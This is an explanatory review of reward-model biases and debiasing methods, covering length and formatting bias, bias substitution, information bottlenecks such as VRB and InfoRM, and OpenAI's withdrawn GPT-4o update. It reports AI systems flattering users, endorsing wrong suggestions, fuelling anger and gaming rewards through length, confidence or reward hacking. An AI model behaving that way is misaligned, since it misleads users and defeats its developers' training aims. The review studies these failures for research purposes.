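Suppose annotators compare replies to a guest who has asked about a hotel. They prefer the reply with more of the facts the guest needs, and each useful fact takes about 20 words. Let $\Delta q$ be the difference between two replies in useful facts and $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length, counted in units of 20 words. If a reward model gives weight $a$ to facts and $b$ to length, its loss on the pair is

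$$-\log\sigma(a\,\Delta q+b\,\Delta\ell)$$

If $\Delta q=\Delta\ell$ in every training pair, only the sum $a+b$ affects the loss. A reward of one point per fact then fits the data as well as one point per 20 words, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. But adding 100 words of padding to a reply earns nothing under the first reward and five points under the second. Real data contain some long, empty replies, but a network can detect length much more easily than usefulness.

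*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured length bias on three preference datasets covering general questions, technical questions and assistant conversations. The labels favoured the longer response in only 56% to 63% of pairs. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the trained reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The researchers tracked each training pair and found that the models scored the two responses nearly equally in most pairs. When the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, even where the label favoured the shorter one. A small set of easy, length-biased examples may therefore have had an outsized effect on what the models learned.

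Policies trained on these rewards wrote longer answers. On the general questions, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained for these questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

They also trained policies on a reward that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred these policies to the starting model about as often as they preferred policies trained on the learned reward (56% against 58% on general questions, and 64% against 63% on conversations). Any preference the annotators had for length can't fully explain this, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on general questions and 52% on conversations, although those answers were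 even longer.

Reward models can learn to favour formatting in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the training data of four reward models. When only one response contained a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The study then used a language model to rewrite responses so that they exaggerated one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the strength of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

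### Irrelevant features and features that help up to a point

An exclamation mark almost never makes a hotel reply more useful, so a developer can remove its influence on the reward entirely. Extra length is sometimes useful, because a reply that gives the price, the parking arrangements and the phone number has to be longer than one that gives only the price. Once a reply has answered the question, though, further words are useless or annoying.

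Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if it adds no information about a response's quality once the prompt and the response's other features are known. By that definition, length is spurious only if the other features already capture everything a longer answer can add. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a related distinction between the amount of information in a response and its desirability in other respects. A response full of trivial details can be as long as one that explores the question in depth.

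Removing all influence of length can therefore remove useful information. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. On general questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On technical questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but a policy trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers that beat the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On conversations, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

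Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so training them to penalise these features overcorrected.

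### Five reward models tested with correctness held fixed

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether such biases persist in strong reward models. Three of their five models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small network.

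To vary length without changing correctness, the researchers used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words while keeping the answer. A reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

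Their correction works on the reward model's activation, the list of numbers $h$ that the network computes just before the score. They averaged the activations for long correct solutions and for short correct ones, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction $p$, called a probe. The correction removes the part of each activation that lies along it:

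$$h'=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher, in percent.

| Reward model | Short, before | Long, before | Short, corrected | Long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
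| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |

DeBERTa scored 83.7% because it favoured long solutions, and here the long ones happened to be correct. When the solutions were of similar length, it did no better than chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias and more often preferred a wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them favouring length, and Fein and colleagues think this curation overcorrected.

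The same four models still tended to score longer responses higher on RewardBench 2, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and score. That could be bias, or the better responses in that benchmark could be longer. The correlation alone doesn't show which, so the mathematics test holds correctness fixed.

Probes also helped with two other biases. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. The correction reduced this loss to less than 2 points for every model. On mathematics questions, the newer models originally scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it at most 5.6% of the time. After the correction, they did so between 52% and 66% of the time. An ideal reward model would always favour the hedge when the answer is wrong, so these models went from strongly penalising doubt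 to being closer to indifferent. The reward models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list of options. Probes reduced this bias in some models but rarely removed it.

### Agreement and writing style

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and AllenAI's otherwise strong model did so 58% of the time.

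A probe for agreement also removed useful behaviour. On MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, it reduced the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions that the model otherwise got wrong, it also reduced the model's acceptance of correct suggestions from 82.6% to 37.2%. The probe detects agreement whether the user is right or wrong, and the models' activations distinguished the two cases poorly.

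The fifth bias is towards the writing style of particular language models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to responses to which Qwen2.5-7B assigned a higher probability than other language models did, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This may be one reason why, as RewardBench 2 reports, it matters whether the policy and the reward model share a base model. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple correction can't remove this bias, because style and content are entangled. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the same claim about agreement, because a classifier could detect style only slightly better than chance after they removed one direction from the activations. The result for length was similar.

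The corrections did little harm to accuracy, and the length correction lowered the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. They also helped strong models little in practice. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the length correction raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the others' by at most 0.2 points. Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning on the corrected rewards.

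### Fixing bias-linked neurons at their medians

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) adjust individual neurons instead of a direction. They chose five features that a program can measure: length, paragraph breaks, the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they computed its correlation with every neuron's activation across 500 examples. When the reward model scores a new response, the method replaces the activations of the most strongly correlated neurons with their median values. Responses of different lengths then produce the same values in those neurons, so the neurons can't contribute to a difference in score.

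They applied this to two reward models, changing 1.7% of the neurons in GRM (2 billion parameters) and 0.085% in FsfairX (7 billion). Most of the neurons linked to the five features were in the early layers, which suggests that the models detect these features before they process much of the text's meaning.

The comparison below includes a simple length penalty. The better response is in the more elaborate style in RM-Bench's easy pairs and in the plainer style in its hard pairs. The third column of results shows how often each reward model chose the longer response when labelling new training data. The last two columns show how often a Llama model trained on those labels with DPO beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of test prompts with a language-model judge. All figures are percentages.

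| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Chose longer response | Wins, adjusted for length | Wins, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7 | 45.7 | 54.9 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 86.2 | 47.6 | 51.7 | 41.9 | 50.1 |
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 49.8 | 63.2 | 37.8 | 49.7 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
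| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 89.0 | 49.0 | 63.4 | 39.5 | 51.2 |

Fixing the neurons avoided the losses caused by the length penalty, and the resulting Llama models won about as often as one trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But the method removed much less bias than the penalty did. FsfairX chose the longer response as often as before and did slightly worse on the hard pairs, so a weaker preference for length can't explain the higher win rates. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the method may have changed too few of FsfairX's neurons. When a second language model, Gemma, was trained with GRM's labels, it did slightly worse on unadjusted wins and on another conversation benchmark.

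The length penalty overcorrected GRM, which then chose the longer response only about a quarter of the time. A Gemma model trained on the resulting labels wrote shorter answers than it had before training. It also averaged 0.66 exclamation marks per answer, compared with 0.50 when trained on the uncorrected labels.

### Corrections that shift the problem

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift bias substitution, meaning that a policy that can no longer gain reward through one feature starts gaining it through another. They tested for it by training a small Llama model on one of the Skywork rewards with a penalty for length, repeating each run with four random seeds. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points per 100 tokens, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA,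 a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that confidence rose because hedging lowers the reward model's score and also adds words, which the penalty discourages. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, and the experiment doesn't show whether overconfidence or the shorter answers caused it.

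A test on ready-made responses can miss such failures. A calibration method by Huang and others estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. A policy, however, learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues compared such responses on AlpacaEval, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

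Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always tell a successful correction from an overcorrection or a substitution, even if the test includes each response's true quality. In the proof, the reward, the correction and the test set stay the same, and changing only the policy's starting point changes the outcome. Developers therefore have to compare policies optimised with and without the correction, and measure features such as confidence and agreement as well as length. None of the 30 published works on corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough to rule out substitution.

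### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals with different weights. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

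A small change in weights can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on user ratings. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.7 points. If the primary signal has 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.2, and training will make it more common.

OpenAI's offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

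OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the ratings caused the problem. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each of several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, "may have played a part". It doesn't say how much each change contributed, and it reports no experiment in which it trained the same model without the new signal. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but also mentioned ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models. The change may therefore have been in how OpenAI used the ratings or how much weight it gave them.

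OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward for this personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased in training with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A spurious feature in the reward for one setting therefore affected the policy in others.

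User ratings can be a useful measure of a finished assistant because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the ratings available for training had to come from conversations with earlier versions, in which extreme flattery was presumably less common. Training on those ratings changed the conversations, much as moving to a new corpus would, and probably made flattery common enough for the ratings' bias towards it to matter. The user trial might not have revealed this, because it also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ultes had the same problem when he scored each policy with the estimator used to train it.

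## A variational bottleneck on a task-oriented reward estimator

Unlike the corrections in the last section, an information bottleneck doesn't require someone to first identify the feature to correct, such as length. It limits how much information about a conversation a reward estimator's internal representation can hold, in the hope that the representation will keep what the estimator needs to score the conversation and drop the rest. In 2020, researchers at Korea University added a bottleneck to GDPL and reported higher success rates with both of its user simulators.

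### Relevant and irrelevant information

The idea comes from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. A recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript of it. Someone who only wants the words can discard the extra information, but someone who wants to identify the speaker can't. Tishby and colleagues therefore define relevance by a second variable, $Y$, such as the transcript or the speaker's name. They look for a compressed representation $Z$ of the input $X$ that keeps as much information as possible about $Y$ and as little as possible about everything else in $X$. In the notation of most later work, the aim is to maximise

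$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each bit that $Z$ carries about the input.

Suppose the record of a hotel booking contains three independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no: whether the guest got what they asked for, whether the stay includes a weekend, and whether the guest said hello. The label depends only on the first. A representation that copies all three facts carries 3 bits about the record and 1 bit about the label, so with $\beta=0.1$ it scores 0.7. One that keeps only the first fact scores 0.9. If $\beta$ is above 1, keeping even the useful bit lowers the score, so the best representation is empty.

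In GDPL, the label is whether a turn came from a human clerk or from the policy, so information is relevant if it helps tell the two apart. That isn't quite the same as helping tell a good booking from a bad one.

### A bound that a network can compute

Calculating $I(Z;X)$ exactly is practical only in special cases, such as when the variables are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced the exact value with an upper bound that a neural network can compute during training.

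The encoder maps an input $x$ to a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of $K$ numbers, then draws the representation $z$ at random from the resulting Gaussian distribution, $e(z\mid x)$. This noise limits how much information $z$ carries about $x$. If the distributions for two inputs overlap heavily, $z$ is a poor guide to which input produced it.

The mutual information compares the distribution for each input with the average over all inputs, $p(z)$:

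$$I(Z;X)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim e(z\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{e(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The difficulty is $p(z)$, because computing it means averaging the encoder's output over every possible input. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution $r(z)$, called the prior, in its place. To see what this does, write

$$\log\frac{e(z\mid x)}{r(z)}=\log\frac{e(z\mid x)}{p(z)}+\log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}$$

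and average both sides over $x$ and $z$. The left side becomes an average KL divergence, the first term on the right becomes the mutual information, and the last term becomes another KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(e(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)=I(Z;X)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\;\ge\;I(Z;X)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the mutual information. The bound is exact if and only if the prior equals $p(z)$.

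The usual prior is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number. If the encoder's $K$ numbers are independent given the input, the divergence for one input has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(e(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\log\sigma_k^2\big)$$

The divergence increases when an encoder moves the mean away from 0 or makes the noise smaller than the prior's. Suppose the encoder represents each turn with one number, $z$, whose mean is 1 for human turns and −1 for the policy's turns, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The divergence is then 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, for every turn. If half the turns are human, the true mutual information between $z$ and the turn is only about 0.49 bits. The best possible guess from $z$ about who produced a turn is right 84% of the time.

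A similar argument gives a lower bound on $I(Z;Y)$, which turns out to be the ordinary classification loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant. Training therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(e(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

where $q(y\mid z)$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label.

Alemi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The error rate was 1.13% with the bottleneck and 1.38% for a similar network without it. When $\beta$ was very small, the encoder reduced its noise almost to zero and the network overfitted. The error rate rose sharply when $\beta$ exceeded about 0.01, because the representation then carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The best networks had bounds of roughly 10 to 100 bits, so they still kept much more information than the label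 required.

### Holding back the discriminator

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) used the same method for a different purpose, to keep a discriminator from becoming too accurate. In adversarial imitation, the policy's reward rises with $D$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. If the discriminator is too accurate, $D$ is close to zero for all of the policy's actions, and the policy can't learn which of them are closer to the expert's.

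Suppose a policy's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the probability a discriminator gives its action, and the policy either books a three-star hotel without asking or clumsily reports that nothing matches. If an expert discriminator gives these actions probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0002, the rewards differ by only 0.0001. A less certain discriminator might give them 0.2 and 0.4, for rewards of 0.22 and 0.51.

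Peng and colleagues put a noisy encoder in front of the discriminator and set a limit, $I_c$, on the average divergence. The training objective is

$$\min_{D,e}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[-\log D(z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log(1-D(z))\big]+\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[\mathrm{KL}(e(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big]-I_c\Big)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is an equal mixture of the expert's behaviour and the policy's. After each training step, the program adjusts the price of information:

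$$\beta\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\beta+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[\mathrm{KL}]-I_c\big)\Big)$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. The price rises while the encoder exceeds the limit and falls when it is below it. Telling the expert from the policy perfectly takes one bit, so a limit below one bit makes a perfect discriminator impossible.

The main experiments trained a simulated human figure to copy recorded movements, with the information limit set to 0.5. The discriminator soon became almost perfectly accurate without the bottleneck, but levelled off at about 80% accuracy with it. The bottleneck also reduced the policy's average error in joint angle from 0.74 to 0.36 radians for a backflip and from 1.31 to 0.40 for a dance. Adding noise without limiting information helped less because, as Peng and colleagues explain, the network can learn a representation in which the noise hardly matters.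 A fixed $\beta$ also did worse than the adjustable one. When it was too small, the results were the same as with no bottleneck, and when it was large, the policy learned faster at first but ended up worse.

Peng and colleagues also added the bottleneck to AIRL, the method GDPL builds on, by placing separate encoders before $g$ and $h$. They learned a reward in one maze, froze it and used it to train a new policy in a mirror image of that maze. GDPL never had a comparable test. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five runs, and higher returns are better. Some rows include a gradient penalty, which discourages sudden jumps in the discriminator's output.

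| Reward learned with | Mirrored maze with one inner wall | Mirrored maze with two inner walls |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| Noisy encoders, no limit on information | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| Bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| Bottleneck, gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

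In the harder maze, AIRL learned nothing useful, whereas the bottleneck combined with a gradient penalty matched the expert. But noisy encoders with no limit on information gave most of the improvement that the bottleneck gave without the penalty, and the remaining difference is well within the variation between runs. The limit mattered in the simpler maze, where removing it lowered the return from −10.0 to −25.5, but a gradient penalty alone worked as well as the bottleneck there. These results show that a bottleneck can help a frozen reward transfer, but the mazes had only two inputs, the agent's horizontal and vertical position, while a dialogue state has hundreds.

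### From GDPL to VRB

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Reward Estimator Bottleneck*, applied the maze design to GDPL. Their method, VRB, has the same aim of stopping the reward estimator from overpowering the policy. One encoder prepares the input of $g$ and another prepares the input of $h$, which scores both the current state and the next one. With $z_g$, $z_h$ and $z_h'$ for the three representations, the estimator's score should be

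$$f=D_g(z_g)+\gamma D_h(z_h')-D_h(z_h)$$

Both the 2020 version and the 2021 journal version by Park, Lee and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term. With a plus sign, the $h$ terms wouldn't cancel over a conversation and could change which policy is best. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the papers present the formula as AIRL's, which has a minus sign there.

The encoders also receive only states, whereas GDPL's $g$ received the act as well. The act still affects the score, because the next state includes the system's previous act. Using only states as input brings VRB closer to the state-only rewards for which Fu and colleagues proved that transfer can work, although the papers don't discuss this connection.

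It isn't clear that GDPL had the problem VRB was meant to solve. Takanobu and colleagues had already dropped AIRL's probability-based discriminator to avoid unstable or vanishing gradients. They trained $f$ directly instead, which raised success from 80.5% to 86.5% in their experiments. Two very small probabilities give nearly equal rewards, but $f$ has no lower bound, so it can still give two bad acts different scores however confident the estimator becomes. Its scores could instead grow without limit, and a bottleneck doesn't prevent this because the penalty applies only to the encoders, not to the networks that turn $z$ into a score. Park and colleagues don't report how accurately either estimator told human turns from the policy's, which would have shown whether one was overpowering the policy.

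### The sign and the average in the penalty

The objective that Park and colleagues print is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]+\varphi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(e(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big]-I_c\Big)$$

with $\varphi=0.001$ and $I_c=0.5$. GDPL maximises the first two terms, which give human turns higher scores than the policy's. Maximising the whole expression would then reward the encoder for letting more information through. Minimising it would compress the information but would also train the estimator to score the policy above the clerks. Neither matches the papers' description. Peng and colleagues also wrote a plus sign, but their objective was a loss to minimise, so the sign has to change when the penalty moves to an objective that GDPL maximises.

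A second difference is that Park and colleagues average the divergence over the policy's conversations alone. Suppose the encoder gives every policy turn exactly the prior distribution and every human turn a mean of 10. The policy's turns then have zero divergence and the lowest possible penalty, yet the estimator can tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. Over an equal mixture of human and policy turns, the average divergence would be 25 nats, fifty times the limit.

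The standard form, adapted to GDPL's objective, corrects both points:

$$\max_{f,e}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\varphi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[\mathrm{KL}(e(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big]-I_c\Big),\qquad\varphi\ge 0$$

The program may have used this form even though the papers don't print it, and the published results can't settle the question.

The papers list a multiplier of 0.001 among the settings and describe no rule for adjusting it. If it stayed fixed, the limit of 0.5 had no effect on training, because it only adds a constant to the objective. The penalty would also have been weak. An encoder that let through 100 nats would have incurred a penalty of 0.1 points, while the turn-level rewards in Takanobu and colleagues' example conversation ranged over about 2 points. Peng and colleagues' finding that a fixed multiplier can be too small to matter may apply here,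 although their loss has a different scale, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Results with the two simulators

Park and colleagues trained and tested VRB on MultiWOZ with the agenda-based simulator and with VHUS, the neural simulator that often responds unreasonably. These figures are from the journal version, and all except the number of turns are percentages.

| | Turns | Match rate | Inform F1 | Success |
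|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda: GDPL | 7.64 | 83.90 | 94.97 | 86.5 |
| Agenda: VRB | 7.59 | 90.87 | 90.97 | 90.4 |
| VHUS: GDPL | 22.43 | 36.21 | 52.58 | 19.7 |
| VHUS: VRB | 20.96 | 44.93 | 56.93 | 20.1 |

With the agenda simulator, VRB made more correct bookings and its success rate rose by 3.9 points, but its inform F1 was lower. One possible reason is that its policy, like the human clerks, volunteered more information that the user hadn't requested.

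With VHUS, the match rate rose by 8.7 points but success rose by only 0.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A policy can improve its match rate by booking the hotel correctly and still fail because it didn't book the train.

The 3.9-point gain with the agenda simulator is larger than the standard error of the difference between two sets of 1,000 conversations, about 1.4 points, but that calculation ignores differences between implementations. The figures for GDPL and the older baselines exactly match those in Takanobu and colleagues' paper, so Park and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning the systems. (The 2020 version also swaps match rate and inform F1 for the four older baselines, so it lists PPO's match rate as 83.34% instead of 69.09%.) Copied figures are a weak basis for comparison because GDPL's success rate has varied so much between reruns. Takanobu,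 Liang and Huang reported the highest rate, 92.1%, which is above VRB's 90.4%.

VRB may also have used a tighter PPO limit on each policy update than GDPL, since its published setting is 2% and GDPL's was 20%. If the 2% isn't a misprint, smaller updates could have made training steadier without any help from the bottleneck. A fair test would run GDPL, VRB and VRB with $\varphi=0$ using the same code and settings. The third version would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the encoders' noise and extra layers, as Peng and colleagues' comparison did. No independent replication of VRB seems to have appeared.

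### Evidence of steadier training

Park and colleagues ran VRB more than 30 times with each simulator and plotted the distribution of results beside PPO's. They report that VRB did better on every measure, with "a much lower standard deviation", despite some bad runs. They give no figures for the spread and include no plot for GDPL. The plot of success with VHUS covers 7.5% to 27.5%, which suggests that single runs can differ by many times the 0.4-point gain.

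Comparing VRB with PPO also doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because PPO trains on the hand-written reward, while VRB has both a learned reward at every turn and a bottleneck. GDPL has a learned reward at every turn but no bottleneck, so a plot of its runs would have shown whether the bottleneck made training more consistent.

The example conversations have the same problem. A user asks for details of an attraction in the south of the city. The PPO policy stops responding when the user asks what type of attraction it is, and the user repeats the question until the conversation ends on turn 22. The VRB policy answers, goes on to book a hotel and finishes in eight turns. The two policies clearly behave differently, but GDPL might have answered the question too.

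### Transfer and reward hacking

The title of the journal version describes VRB as a step "Towards Robust Reward Estimator", but the experiments test robustness only by measuring how well VRB performs with each of two simulators. As with GDPL, the VHUS results probably come from a new estimator and policy trained with VHUS, since Park and colleagues conclude that training a policy with VHUS "remains a hurdle to overcome". If so, the experiments did not test whether a reward learned with one simulator works with the other.

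They also didn't hold out a domain from training. Researchers could repeat Li and colleagues' test on an unseen hotel domain with and without the bottleneck, but the result is hard to predict. The bottleneck might help by making the encoder discard details that matter only for restaurants and trains. But the penalty constrains the encoder's output only for training conversations. None of those contains a request for parking, so the penalty doesn't limit where the encoder will place one.

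Park and colleagues also didn't test for reward hacking, which would require comparing the learned reward with actual success as training continues. They report only final results. They don't give the frequency of repeated exchanges or early *no-offer* endings, the two failures that Shimoyama and colleagues later found in policies trained on GDPL's rewards.

There is little reason to expect a bottleneck to stop the repetition if the estimator is frozen, because the bottleneck can only remove information from GDPL's state, which already lacks a count of earlier offers.

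## An information bottleneck in preference reward models

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2024) applied the same kind of bottleneck to the reward models of chat assistants and tested whether it prevents reward hacking. Its reward model passes each response through a small noisy layer before scoring it. In a simulated experiment, policies trained on InfoRM kept improving while policies trained on an ordinary reward model got worse. But when another group used InfoRM to train a policy for mathematics, the policy's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0%.

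### The objective and the loss

Let $X$ be a prompt with two responses, $Y$ the label showing which response people preferred, and $S$ the internal representation. InfoRM's stated aim is to maximise

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

The second term counts only the information about the input that the label doesn't already give. The hotel record from the previous section has three yes-or-no facts, and only the first determines the label. At $\beta=0.1$, copying all three facts scores 0.8 and keeping only the first scores 1. Under Tishby and colleagues' objective, the scores were 0.7 and 0.9, because that objective also penalizes the useful bit.

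The loss that Miao and colleagues actually train on penalises $I(X;S)$ instead, through the same variational upper bound that Alemi and colleagues used. This changes very little. Since $S$ depends only on $X$ and random noise, $I(X;S)=I(S;Y)+I(X;S\mid Y)$, and therefore

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)=(1+\beta)\,I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S)$$

The stated aim is therefore Tishby and colleagues' objective with the information term weighted by $\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is 0.091 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

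In the network, a language model reads the prompt and one response. An extra layer, which works like Alemi and colleagues' encoder, turns its final internal state into a noisy representation $s$ of up to 128 numbers. A small network $g$ then turns $s$ into a score. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)+\beta\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x_w)\,\|\,r\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x_l)\,\|\,r\big)\Big)$$

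where $p(s\mid x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian distribution and $r$ is the standard Gaussian prior. The first part is the usual preference loss. The penalty covers both responses and has the right sign, unlike the one printed for VRB.

The penalty is also strong. A model that ignores the responses has a preference loss of 0.69 and incurs no penalty, so successful training must end with a total loss below 0.69. At $\beta=0.1$, the setting that worked best, the two KL terms must therefore sum to less than 6.9 nats on average, or about 5 bits per response. Alemi and colleagues' best image classifiers let through 10 to 100 bits.

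### A simulation with flipped labels and unfamiliar prompts

Miao and colleagues began with the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies had 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing this kind of training. For each of 20,000 instructions, the gold model labeled one of two responses as better. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained policies with PPO on 20,000 other instructions.

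With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and flipped labels made this worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without flipped labels. Adding the bottleneck also raised the final gold score more than switching to a larger proxy did.

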